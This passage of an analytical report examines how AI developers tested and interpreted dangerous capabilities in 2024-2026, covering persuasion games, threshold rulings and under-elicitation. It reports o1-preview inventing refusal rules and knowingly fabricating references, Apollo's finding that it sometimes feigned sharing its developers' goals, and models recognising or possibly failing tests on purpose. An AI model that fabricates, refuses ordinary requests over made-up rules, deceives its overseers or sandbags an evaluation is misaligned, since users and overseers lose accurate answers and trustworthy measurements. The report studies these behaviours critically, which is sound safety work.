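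| Political messages: share preferred to GPT‑4o's | Baseline | 48.8% | 53.9% |
| MakeMePay: share of games with a payment | 1.1% | 25.8% | 11.6% |
| MakeMeSay: share of games won | 26.2% | 49.8% | 49.0% |

The increases in the two games are by far the largest. OpenAI labelled both games "contextual", its term for tests that do not affect a risk rating. Giving them less weight was reasonable, since GPT‑4o may be easier or harder to manipulate than a person. But manipulation over several turns is a large part of fraud, and the tests that counted towards the rating covered only single pieces of writing. OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium, the same as GPT‑4o, without counting the skill that had improved most.

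Google tested whether Gemini 1.0 could persuade or deceive human participants in conversation. This test is closer to the real risk than either of OpenAI's games.

### Deception and self-reasoning

To deceive its supervisors well, and not just a stranger for money, a model would need to understand its own situation, for example that it is an AI system under test and that its behaviour will affect what happens to it. Google DeepMind's self-reasoning evaluations tested for such abilities. A low score supports an inability argument, because a model can hardly exploit a situation it doesn't understand. The company still argued this way a year later, when *Gemini 2.5* cited the models' limited awareness of their situation as evidence that the risk of severe harm from deception was low.

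Anthropic ran no dedicated test of self-reasoning for Claude 3, but it noticed a hint of the ability by accident. In a standard memory test, researchers hide an unrelated sentence in a long collection of documents and ask the model to find it. Opus found a sentence about pizza toppings among essays on programming and careers, then added that someone might have put it there to check whether it was paying attention. Anthropic warned that such artificial tests could become less useful as models improve. Tests of dangerous abilities could also become less useful, because a model that recognises a test could choose to fail it.

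OpenAI looked for deception in the written reasoning that its o1 models produce before they answer. It had GPT‑4o read the reasoning and the answer, and flag cases where the model knowingly gave false information or left out something important. GPT‑4o flagged 180 of 102,443 responses, or 0.17%. In 91 of these, the model invented a rule against answering and held back information to comply with it. In another 43, it made up facts, usually references to articles or books, and its reasoning showed that it knew they were invented. The remaining 46 were mostly harmless. OpenAI found no case of the model deceiving a user for any purpose other than satisfying the request.

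The monitor was 92% accurate on a small set of examples OpenAI had prepared. That 8% error rate can't have applied to honest responses in the main study, because wrongly flagging even 1% of them would have produced about 1,000 flags. The prepared examples may have been harder, or the monitor's errors may have been mainly missed deceptions. If it missed many, the true rate of deception could be well above 0.17%. OpenAI also acknowledged that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer.

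The study measured how often a model deceives users in ordinary conversation, whereas a below-threshold claim is about what the model could do. OpenAI used prompts written to resemble normal ChatGPT use, which give a model little reason to deceive. Apollo Research tested o1-preview in situations that gave it a reason to deceive, and saw it sometimes pretend to share its developers' goals. The December card also presents the 0.17% figure as a result for o1, although the responses came from o1-preview.

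### Which risks the frameworks covered

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Threshold from 2023; five tasks on Claude 3 | Threshold only at Critical; tasks on GPT‑4o and the o1 models | Threshold from May 2024; milestone tests on Gemini 1.0 |
| AI research | Threshold from October 2024; no separate test on Claude 3 | Threshold at High; interviews, software problems and contests | Threshold from May 2024; some self-improvement tasks within the replication tests |
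| Persuasion | No threshold or separate test | Threshold at High; opinion studies, ratings and games | No threshold; conversations with volunteers |
| Deception of developers | No threshold or separate test | No separate threshold; monitoring of o1-preview's reasoning | No threshold; self-reasoning tests |

OpenAI had the widest coverage. Anthropic published the fewest tests in this area, but it was the only company to publish both a numerical warning threshold for replication and a result to compare with it. Google DeepMind tested for persuasion and self-reasoning before it had a framework, then left both out of the framework it wrote.

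### How soon models outgrew the tests

Some test scores were already near the maximum when the companies published them. GPT‑4o scored 95% on interview coding questions, which left almost no room for a better model to score higher with the same number of attempts. OpenAI's replication tasks had the opposite problem in 2024, since none of its models passed the full versions.

Developers and evaluators have since turned to task length, the time a skilled person would need for the work a model can complete. It puts easy and hard tasks on one scale, so models take longer to reach its limit than they do with a fixed set of questions. Anthropic moved toward this measure in October 2024, when it set its checkpoint for autonomy at software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. OpenAI's interview problems, which take about an hour, would fall below that range. By February 2026, less than two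 years after the Claude 3 card, Anthropic was surveying its staff on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, a question that none of the 2024 tests could have helped answer.

The length of task a model can complete also depends on how the test is run. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising an agent's computation limit changes the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast the best models appear to improve. The 2024 tests had similar limits, such as 24 hours for an entry in MLE-bench, although OpenAI allowed up to 100 hours in some experiments. With larger budgets, some of these tests might have become too easy for models sooner than the published scores suggest.

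## How developers turned test results into threshold judgments

Developers had to interpret test scores to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. In 2024, Anthropic compared Claude 3's scores with numerical warning lines and had experts review results that looked worrying. An internal committee at OpenAI read all the results and recommended a rating. Google DeepMind published scores and descriptions, but its framework did not yet specify which scores would count as reaching a threshold.

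| | Anthropic: Claude 3 card | OpenAI: framework and GPT‑4o card | Google DeepMind: framework of May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | A numerical warning line in each area tested | Definitions in words, plus unpublished thresholds for persuasion | A "pass" condition that the company had yet to define |
| Who interprets the results | Expert advisers and consultants | Safety Advisory Group | No person or body named |
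| Who decides | Not named | Company leadership, which the board can overrule | Not named |

### Anthropic and the 30% result

Anthropic gave experts a different role in each area. It described no expert review for the autonomy tests, where the number of tasks passed determined whether a model had crossed the threshold. In biology, specialists would have reviewed a high score and could have concluded either that the risk was real or that the threshold was too cautious. In hacking, a score counted as crossing the threshold only once experts agreed.

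Claude 3 Opus scored 30% on one hacking task, which required it to find and describe an advanced weakness in a program. Anthropic's advisers read the transcripts and did not find them concerning. Opus had needed substantial hints, and the test assumed that an attacker had already reached the difficult last step, so the advisers concluded that Opus had not crossed the threshold.

It isn't clear whether the advisers' opinion decided the verdict. The rule required successes in at least two of six classes of task, so success on a single task was not enough. Their opinion was decisive only if Opus had also succeeded in one of the other five classes. Anthropic cited the advisers' reasoning to explain the verdict but did not publish the number of classes in which Opus succeeded.

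There is a good case for this kind of judgment, because the threshold concerns real attacks and a test score is only a proxy for the ability to carry one out. Someone who can give the model substantial hints about a weakness already has much of the skill the test is supposed to detect, and help with the last step is useless to someone who can't reach it. Reading transcripts also catches errors that counting passes can't, as OpenAI found when its staff rejected replication runs that an automatic grader had passed. And if harmless models keep crossing a score cutoff that leaves no room for judgment, the company will be tempted to raise it.

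But Anthropic knew before the test that it would start at the last step, and could have decided then whether a success with hints would count. A threshold does little to constrain a company that can decide after seeing the score which successes to ignore.

Starting at the last step should also have made the test a more sensitive warning. As with Anthropic's simplified autonomy tasks, a failure on the easier version is informative only if the company would also take a success seriously. If it would dismiss a success because the test was easy, no result could count against the model.

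Reviewing only the high scores also makes it more likely that dangerous models are missed. Suppose 80% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones score above the line. If reviewers dismiss nine in ten of the false alarms, only 3% of harmless models are still flagged. But if they also wrongly dismiss a quarter of the true alarms, only 60% of dangerous models are still flagged. The reviewers never see the 20% of dangerous models that scored below the line, so they can't correct those misses.

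The advisers were probably right about Claude 3, because Opus made no meaningful progress on any of the hacking tests without hints. The same procedure would be harder to trust with a stronger model. Anthropic could have made it stricter by scoring runs with and without hints separately, and by getting the advisers' opinions before they knew how the result would affect the release. Anthropic also did not disclose whether the advisers were its own employees.

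### OpenAI's committee and its written definitions

OpenAI described its decision process in more detail than the other two companies. Under its 2023 framework, a Preparedness team runs the tests and reports each month to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints. The group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The framework also lets leadership decide without the group, so that the group cannot block a decision by delaying it.

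OpenAI published one fully mechanical rule: a model's overall rating equals its highest rating in any category. For GPT‑4o, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended "borderline medium" for persuasion and Low for every other category, which made the model Medium overall.

OpenAI defined its category ratings in words. The only number in its definitions of Medium is in the one for cybersecurity, which gives the example of a model that more than doubles the speed of skilled operators on tasks such as turning a known exploit into an attack. Checking this would have required timing people with and without the model. OpenAI tested GPT‑4o on capture-the-flag tasks without human operators, so the scores can't be compared with that number.

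The framework also contains a sample scorecard, with "X%" and "Y%" where the results would go. In the biological example, a model is rated Low if adding it to a search engine helps neither experts nor students write better instructions. OpenAI stressed that the details were only illustrative, but GPT‑4o fits this description of Low poorly, because novices apparently did much better with it than with the internet alone.

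OpenAI's formal definition of Low has the same problem, because it covers models whose information is about as useful as textbooks and search engines. Medium requires a model to make experts better able to create a known threat. A model that greatly improves novices' written answers, but doesn't make anyone better able to build a weapon, fits neither definition. OpenAI chose Low without explaining why.

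The autonomy rating is even harder to reconcile with the definitions. A model can reach Medium by either robustly completing varied chains of actions and acquiring resources, or carrying out well-specified coding tasks in a "standalone, toy, or handcrafted repository" with basic scaffolding. OpenAI concluded that GPT‑4o could not robustly take autonomous actions, which addresses the first condition. It did not explain why the model also failed the coding condition, although GPT‑4o had fixed some of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified. By December, o1 had fixed about twice as many and was still rated Low. The definition doesn't set a minimum success rate for coding tasks, though OpenAI may have expected a higher one than these models achieved.

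These doubts show that a definition in words does little to constrain a rating when nobody has specified which test to use and what score is enough, though the doubts don't affect whether OpenAI could release the models.

Persuasion was the exception, because OpenAI based those ratings on "pre-registered thresholds". Researchers in medicine and psychology pre-register a study by recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data, usually in a public registry, so that others can check whether they changed the plan. OpenAI did not publish its thresholds, so outsiders have to trust that it set them when it said it did and applied them as written. The thresholds may still have constrained OpenAI's own staff, as the cautious Medium rating for GPT‑4o's text suggests.

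Readers can estimate the thresholds if they guess which results OpenAI based its ratings on. If the text rating depended on how often GPT‑4o beat professional writers, three wins out of twelve was just enough for Medium. If the voice rating depended on the size of the effect, 78% of a human voice's effect was too little for Medium. That would be consistent with the framework, which defines Medium as about as persuasive as typical human writing or conversation. These results don't help locate the threshold for High.

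OpenAI described GPT‑4o as "borderline medium" and wrote that it had only marginally crossed from Low, which implies that it was far from High. This is useful, but OpenAI gave no scale for measuring the distance. OpenAI was most precise about the boundary between Low and Medium, even though both ratings had the same consequences for release.

OpenAI later removed that boundary. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* reduced the company's levels to High and Critical, both of which require safeguards. The advisory group now reviews whether those safeguards are sufficient and can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection, but leadership still makes the final decision.

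### Google DeepMind's missing pass mark

In *Gemini*, Google originally described its dangerous-capability tests as an early warning system that showed where the company should invest in safety next, not as a way to decide whether to release a model. A summary in words may be enough to guide that investment, because it doesn't require deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold.

In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind promised early warning evaluations with a specific pass condition. The evaluations had to be sensitive enough for the company to be confident that a model would pass them before it came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a Critical Capability Level. If a model passed before safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. This is a sensible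 decision rule, but Google DeepMind had not yet chosen the tests or the scores.

The original Gemini 1.5 report, from February 2024, predates the Critical Capability Levels. When Dragan and colleagues introduced the levels in May, they made only a general claim about present-day models and did not match any test result to any level. The table of hacking results in *Gemma 2* that summer includes Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores, such as 4 of 13 on the company's own tasks, but gives no pass mark. Readers can see that 4 is low, but they can't tell from the table what score would have made Google DeepMind react.

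A year later, *Gemini 2.5* stated explicitly for each area that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of the levels. Google also reported a significant increase in the help the model could give attackers, and responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards for the first level of cyber uplift. Such a response requires a framework with a stage between "safe" and "threshold reached", which the general claim of May 2024 did not have. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google published a separate document, the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, organised around the levels.

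### Stein-Perlman's criticism

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the newsletter AI Lab Watch, argued in June 2025 that developers usually don't explain why their results imply safety. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he reviewed the biological and hacking tests that each company had recently published.

| Company and area | What the company concluded | What it published | What Stein-Perlman found missing |
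|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Models such as o3 are "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, but not there yet | Four tests: one close to its maximum, the others at or above expert level | Why expert-level scores are compatible with the conclusion |
| Google DeepMind, biology | Gemini 2.5 Pro does not consistently or completely help with the key stages | Six multiple-choice tests | Human scores, and a result that would change the conclusion |
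| Anthropic, biology | Claude Sonnet 4 is below the threshold | Many tests with "thresholds" | What most of the thresholds mean, and which tests matter to the verdict |
| OpenAI, hacking | Models do not succeed sufficiently on professional tasks | 70% for Deep Research | What score would be sufficient |
| Google DeepMind, hacking | Models lack dangerous ability | Fairly low scores | The thresholds |
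| Anthropic, hacking | Claude Opus 4 lacks dangerous ability | 1 of 1 easy and 1 of 3 medium network tasks, and better results than a model that had passed two of three simulated networks | How these results rule out danger |

The criticism is strongest where the scores are high. If a model does as well as experts on every test and the developer still judges it to be below the threshold, the developer must believe either that the tests leave out something essential or that the results are misleading. Either belief could be correct, but then the test results don't support the judgment, and the developer should publish its real reason. The criticism applies less to Google DeepMind's hacking results, which Stein-Perlman accepted were low enough to suggest the conclusion was true.

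He also found that a developer can stop trusting a test and later go back to citing it. Anthropic had written that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did too well on one set of biology questions for the set to still rule out danger. In the report on its next models, Anthropic placed them below that test's threshold without repeating the warning.

The companies sometimes explained their judgments. For one type of hacking task, Anthropic argued that a model without the necessary skills was unlikely to run an attack alone or help an expert much, since real systems are more complex and resist repeated attempts. Stein-Perlman quoted this argument in a footnote. It is the kind of explanation he wanted, because it connects failure on a test to the absence of a danger, and readers can dispute that connection. He allowed that some of the companies' unexplained choices might also be justified, but complained that readers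 can't find out. He thought a company could easily add an explanation of how it interprets its results and what would change its mind.

He was writing about 2025, but his argument also applies to OpenAI's 2024 cards. OpenAI reported high scores alongside Low ratings and, at least outside persuasion, did not specify what score would have raised those ratings. The argument applies less well to Claude 3, because Anthropic had specified what results would change its assessment in all three areas. Its failure was to publish too few of the results. By his account, Anthropic's 2025 report had more test results but a less clear rule for interpreting them.

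### When a developer can no longer rule out the danger

Anthropic acknowledged in the Claude 3 card that its results "do not comprehensively rule out risk". It still classified the models as ASL-2 because the tests had shown no sign of catastrophic risk. In May 2025, it responded to similar uncertainty in the opposite way, by applying ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 calls this a "precautionary, provisional action", taken because the company could not clearly rule out that the model needed the safeguards.

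Both the evidence and the reasoning had changed. Opus 4 did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tasks related to acquiring a virus and behaved more worryingly when experts probed it. Several outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Under the old approach, Anthropic could still have called these results inconclusive and kept the model at ASL-2. But the second edition of its policy required an affirmative case for that, and staff could not make one for Opus 4.

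Anthropic had also changed how it reached the decision. It tested several versions of each model from different points in training, including helpful-only ones, and pooled their scores. One internal team wrote a report on the results and another criticised it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, received both documents and made the decision. Pooling scores guards against missing an ability that an earlier version showed but the final version, by chance, did not. The critique gives the decision-makers a second view, but the team that wrote it works for the same company, and the chief executive is also responsible for the company's commercial success.

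Anthropic could act cautiously because the safeguards were ready. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had not needed them, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had begun building them in anticipation of later models. Acting on the same doubt in March 2024 would have been far more disruptive, because a model that crossed a warning line had to wait for stronger safeguards or for new tests that cleared it. A company in that position has a strong reason to interpret an ambiguous result favourably, whether or not Anthropic did so.

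Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is 20 times as bad as adding safeguards to a harmless one. The company should then add safeguards if it thinks the model has more than a 1 in 21 chance of being dangerous, or about 5%. If safeguards are so expensive or slow that the two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff rises to 50%. The same test results can therefore justify different decisions, so a reader needs to know how much doubt the developer will tolerate, but Anthropic did not put a number on "clearly rule out".

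OpenAI handled a similar doubt differently. In 2025 it wrote that its models were on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats, which was its threshold for High, but it continued to place them below that level. On the evidence in Stein-Perlman's post, o3 had matched or beaten experts on most of the tests. Anthropic's rule would have made it hard to keep such a model under the weaker safeguards without a positive argument that it was safe.

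Anthropic still made below-threshold claims in the same release. It kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 because the model had improved less than Opus 4, and it ruled out Opus 4 needing the next level, ASL-4. Stein-Perlman objected that being weaker than Opus 4 does not make Sonnet 4 safe. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the claim about Opus 4 because Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3 and had not published a definition. A company spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had redefined the levels as sets of safeguards. The reply has some force, because the ASL-4 safeguards don't determine whether a model is dangerous enough to need them. To check Anthropic's claim, a reader would need to know which capability triggers those safeguards and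 what test result would have shown that Opus 4 had it.

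## Elicitation effort behind the reported scores

A test score depends on the testers' work as well as on the model's ability. If a model fails because it refused to answer, lacked a tool or ran out of steps, its score is too low, and an attacker who fixes the problem has a more capable model than the developer reported. Weak elicitation nearly always lowers scores, though some other errors raise them, such as when a model has already seen the answers in training.

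Poor prompting in a dangerous-capability test makes a model look safer, and a low score lets the company release it without further safeguards. Developers therefore lack the commercial reason to prompt well that they have when testing coding ability, where poor prompting makes their product look worse. Anthropic wrote in May 2024 that good testing involves "a concerted effort to pass evaluations", because a well-resourced attacker who stole the model would make the same effort.

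### The main techniques

| Technique | What the testers change | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | They use a helpful-only version or find other ways to get an answer | The model knows the answer but declines to give it |
| Better prompts and scaffolds | They rewrite the instructions, add worked examples, or supply tools and memory | The model misreads the task or loses track of its work |
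| More attempts | They run the task several times and count any success, or keep the best answer | The model fails by bad luck |
| More steps | They let the model work for longer | The model runs out of steps on the way to a solution |
| Fine-tuning | They train the model further on similar tasks | The model has the knowledge but has not learned to apply it to this kind of task |

Adding one line to the prompt improved results on the memory test in which Claude 3 Opus found the sentence about pizza. Anthropic used the line to begin the model's answer, which made the models refuse less and so find the hidden sentence more often.

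Testers can't always correct for refusals by leaving out the refused questions. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions about weapons and refuses 30 of the 100. If the refusals are unrelated to what it knows, it will score about 60% on the remaining 70. But safety training targets dangerous answers, so the model may refuse mainly when it knows a dangerous answer. If it knew the answers to all 30 refused questions, it would get 30 of the remaining 70 right, and the corrected score of 43% would still be far below 60%.

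Fine-tuning can reveal the most capability, but it also takes the most resources, because it requires training data for each dangerous task and produces a more dangerous model that the developer then has to protect. Whether a developer needs it depends on which attackers the evaluation is meant to cover. A paying customer can rewrite prompts, build a scaffold and try many times, while someone who has stolen the model can also retrain it.

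### How much the techniques add

Anthropic measured the effect of some of these techniques on ordinary benchmarks. The Claude 3 card gives scores for Opus with and without chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It also gives scores with and without majority voting, in which the testers collect 32 answers and use the most common one. The October 2024 addendum to the card gives two scores for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OSWorld, a benchmark in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen.

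| Benchmark and model | Change in method | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge), Claude 3 Opus | Chain-of-thought | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Claude 3 Opus | Majority of 32 answers | 53.3% | 59.5% |
| MATH (mathematics problems), Claude 3 Opus | Majority of 32 answers | 61% | 73.7% |
| OSWorld, upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 steps and an optimized prompt, instead of 15 steps | 14.9% | 22% |

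The gains range from about 1 to 13 percentage points. The smallest is on MMLU, where Opus was already close to the maximum. On MATH, majority voting also raised the score of Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle model of the family, from 40.5% to 55.1%, about 70% of the way to Opus's score without voting. Changing the method can therefore raise a score nearly as much as using a larger model.

The OSWorld result is closest to the tests of autonomy and hacking, because the model has to act over many steps. Anthropic changed the step limit and the prompt together, so the two figures can't be used to tell which change mattered more. If OSWorld had been a dangerous-capability test with a warning line at 20%, the model would have crossed it with only one of the two methods.

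None of these benchmarks measures a dangerous ability, and the effect could be smaller or larger on tests that do. Results on hacking suggest it can be larger. Turtayev and colleagues raised GPT‑4o's score on high-school hacking tasks from 50% to 83%, mainly by improving the scaffold.

### What the developers disclosed

| Model | What the developer disclosed about elicitation | What a reader still can't tell |
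|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (March) | A lower-refusal version, several rounds of testing, and signs that scores were too low | How much each round of elicitation added |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | "Internal research techniques" to get past refusals, and a warning that scores might be too low | Which techniques, and how well they worked |
| GPT‑4o (August) | "Custom training where relevant" | Which tests used a specially trained model |
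| o1-preview (September) | Scores with and without safety training on some tests; 12 attempts and 60 rounds on hacking tasks | How much of the gain over GPT‑4o came from the longer tests |
| o1 (December) | "Updated evaluation methodology" for hacking | What OpenAI had changed |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Counts of hacking tasks solved, leaving out tasks that need the internet | How much a better scaffold would have raised the counts |

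For Claude 3, Anthropic improved both the model and the elicitation between rounds of tests. This was sensible, but it means that any rise in scores could have come from better training or better testing. Anthropic could have separated the two effects by running the new prompts and scaffolds on an earlier version of the model. The gain over that version's original score would have shown directly how much the first round missed, and roughly how much the last round might still be missing.

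Anthropic acknowledged in the card that better elicitation might have raised Opus's results in all three areas it tested. This admission is useful, but readers can't tell from it how large any shortfall was.

In June, Anthropic had to deal with refusals more directly because it tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had already had safety training. It measured how often the model refused questions in each area, then used the unnamed research techniques to obtain answers and estimate how a helpful-only version would have scored. It warned that the estimate could still be too low because safety training may make a model "hedge concerning answers". Hedging is harder to detect than refusal because a vague or incomplete answer looks the same whether it results from safety training or a lack of knowledge. The addendum contains no scores from these tests, so readers can't adjust them for a possible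 underestimate.

OpenAI's phrase "custom training where relevant" could cover anything from removing refusals to training on the test tasks. A reader can identify one case, the helpful-only version used in the biological trial. For the hacking and autonomy tests, a reader can't tell whether GPT‑4o's low scores came from a specially trained model or the ordinary one. A score of 0% on a replication task is much stronger evidence for a Low rating if OpenAI had first trained the model to use the tools.

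OpenAI disclosed more about the o1 models. The professional hacking score of o1-preview rose from 7.3% in September to 16% in December, which suggests that the elicitation method had a large effect. The model was on sale throughout that time, and anyone who relied on the September score underestimated the model's performance by more than half.

Google DeepMind's most informative work on elicitation was on the previous generation of models. Phuong and colleagues had an expert choose among actions proposed by Gemini 1.0, which in effect measured how much help the model needed to succeed. This is one way to estimate how much improvement better elicitation would have to produce. *Gemma 2* reports hacking scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro without any such measure.

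### Anthropic's report of May 2024

Anthropic was more candid in its separate evaluations report on Claude 3 Opus than in the model card. In passages quoted by Stein-Perlman (2024) in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic said it expected that it had "substantially under-elicited" the model, and that fine-tuning, better prompting and better scaffolding could increase the model's capabilities "quite substantially". The evaluation teams still did not believe that Opus crossed any warning line, but they listed ways their tests could have missed a crossing.

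Anthropic made the "lower-refusal version" in the card by training refusals out of a model that already had them, which it considered worse than training a helpful-only model from scratch. It thought this process could have damaged the model's abilities or made them harder to draw out. The tested version may therefore have been less capable than the model customers could buy, a possibility Anthropic doesn't mention in the card. If it was less capable, the second premise of a below-threshold claim, that the tested model is at least as capable as the released one, was also false.

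Anthropic's prompts and scaffolds were probably far from the best available, especially in the tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company concluded that it might be substantially underestimating what outsiders could get from its models.

In the report, Anthropic's teams also informally estimate what would happen after three more months of work on elicitation with no further pretraining, the main and most expensive stage of training. They gave Opus a 30% chance of crossing the warning line for autonomy, a 30% chance of crossing at least one of the lines for weapons, and a 5% chance of crossing the lines for hacking. The chance of crossing a line in at least one area would be 53% if these outcomes were independent, but it could range from 30% if they overlapped as much as possible to 65% if they never coincided.

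These figures are less precise than they look. An employee who contributed to them explained that they included much uncertainty about which warning lines the company would use in the next round. Even so, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind attached a comparable estimate to the 2024 scores described in earlier sections. The Claude 3 card reported only that Opus was "clearly below" the line for autonomy, so a reader would probably not have guessed that Anthropic's own staff put the chance of crossing it so high.

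Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety work, wrote its own reflections on possible under-elicitation. Anthropic gave these to its board and summarised them for the US Department of Commerce.

### The October 2024 admission

When the second edition of its policy took effect in October 2024, Anthropic published a list of ways it had fallen short of the first. Some evaluations had "lacked some basic elicitation techniques", such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N, in which testers generate several answers and keep the best. Anthropic wrote that it had recorded the gaps in an internal report, believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and had begun to track such gaps systematically. It did not identify the evaluations or publish their scores with the techniques added.

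Neither technique was new to Anthropic. Seven months earlier, it had reported Opus's mathematics and science scores using chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting, which is closely related to best-of-N. The omission fits the incentive problem described above, but haste is at least as likely an explanation. Anthropic said in the same update that testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over better methods. It had finished its latest round three days late to improve elicitation, and it extended the interval between rounds to six months.

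Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published on the same day, describes the problem more mildly, saying that the missing techniques might have produced "slightly better model performance". On the benchmarks in the Claude 3 card, "slightly" would fairly describe the effect of chain-of-thought on MMLU, but not the effect of majority voting on MATH.

Stein-Perlman did not believe that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, because Anthropic had reported substantial under-elicitation in May and had now admitted leaving out basic techniques. A member of the Alignment Stress Testing team clarified that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but that the model was so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take it across them. Stein-Perlman also thought it unlikely that the model would cross them.

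The corrected version is a better argument, but it makes a different claim. The original statement implies that the scores were roughly right, whereas the corrected argument starts from the premise that they were too low and relies entirely on the margin. It also concerns the thresholds themselves, which are meant to lie beyond the warning lines, so it is compatible with the 30% forecasts.

In its new policy, Anthropic promised that elicitation would include at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and minimising refusals. This addresses the faults listed in the May report more directly than it addresses the missing techniques, best-of-N and chain-of-thought, because those require no training.

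### Whether the margins were wide enough

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a buffer such that a model that only just failed the warning tests should need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. The company repeated its tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which left a factor of 1.5 to cover everything else, including weak elicitation and improvements after training.

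Anthropic later estimated that improvements after training bring a threefold gain a year, which is a factor of about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. Only the three-month gain fits within the remaining factor of 1.5. This is a worst case, because it assumes that the company also trained a model with four times the effective compute in the same period. A model that had narrowly failed the tests and received no further pretraining would take about 20 months to use up the whole sixfold buffer.

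The calculation also assumes that the tests captured the model's full ability at the time. If weak elicitation had hidden a factor of 2, only a factor of 3 would remain, and a year of improvements would use it up. Stein-Perlman suspected that a factor of 3 a year was too high, in which case the buffer would last longer. Nobody can settle this from the published evidence, because Anthropic did not estimate, in the same units as the buffer, how much its tests had missed.

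Anthropic also couldn't show that the buffer was sixfold. In October 2024 it said that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer. It could not confidently predict the buffer's size with its techniques, so it relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions". It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It did not name the domain or publish the observations.

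The autonomy tests, in which the threshold and the warning line were both a 50% success rate, show how a margin can be smaller than it appears. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post pointed out that the 2023 policy describes its five tasks only as placeholders for a much larger class of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours and lead towards replication. On this reading, the threshold is success on half of the larger class, and the warning line is success on half of a sample of five. Stein-Perlman, who had accused Anthropic of relabelling its threshold as a warning line, withdrew the accusation.

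But a sample of five tasks gives little protection. A model that can do half of the tasks in the larger class and always fails the rest has a 50% chance of passing two or fewer of five randomly chosen tasks, which would put it below the warning line. Even a model that can do 60% of them would stay below the line 32% of the time. Counting one success in ten attempts as a pass helps only if the model's ability is spread more evenly across tasks. A model that succeeds on half of its attempts at every task would pass nearly all of them and trigger the warning.

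The forecasts suggest that Opus was also fairly close to some of the warning lines. If three months of better prompting and scaffolding had a 30% chance of taking the model over a line, ordinary progress in elicitation could close the gap between its score and that line. The model's safety then depended on the second gap, between the warning line and the threshold, which Anthropic could not measure with confidence.

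A commenter asked Anthropic's staff how high such a forecast would have to be before the company treated the line as already crossed. An employee who had contributed to the estimates answered that no forecast should have that effect, because the warning lines were already conservative, a pause would disrupt other work, and the company would repeat its tests early if it found a technique likely to change the result. The employee also feared that staff would stop giving honest forecasts if a high number could halt development. That concern is a good reason to keep forecasts separate from the decision rule. However, repeating the tests protects the public only if the company discovers better techniques before attackers do.

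Google DeepMind had not yet chosen the tests that would establish the buffer in its framework, and OpenAI relied on the distance between its Low, Medium and High ratings as its margin. None of the three companies published data showing that its margin was larger than the gains that better elicitation could produce.

Even without a complete theory of elicitation, a developer could test last year's model with this year's methods, record how far the score rises, and place the warning line at least that far below the threshold. If the score rises from 20% to 35%, the line should be at least 15 points below the threshold. This margin would not account for a sudden breakthrough, but it would be based on measurement rather than assertion.

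### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later reports show that weak elicitation continued after the first round of frameworks. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* compares scores on part of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks written by METR. METR obtained 0.51 from the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Anthropic obtained 0.21 from the same model and 0.24 from its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the difference between the testers was ten times the difference between the models.

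Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not explain why. The scores may differ for an innocent reason, such as different time limits. But time limits are part of elicitation, so this would not show that the lower score better reflected what the model could do.

Stein-Perlman also noted in that post that OpenAI and Anthropic were giving models only one attempt at AI research tasks, although Anthropic had previously planned to allow ten. He thought the companies' reported scores were sometimes "massively" below their models' true capabilities, but he described his examples as cherry-picked because too little information was public for a systematic comparison. His examples therefore show that large gaps occur, but they don't establish how common those gaps are.

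In most of these cases the models were probably still below the thresholds, as Anthropic's staff had argued in 2024. That defence works only when models are far below them. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed its threshold for AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. An elicitation error that would not have changed the verdict on Claude 3 could change it for a model that close to the threshold. Testers now also have to consider that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Anthropic investigated this possibility for Claude Opus 4.6, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined it in four models.

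## Third-party evaluators: findings and access

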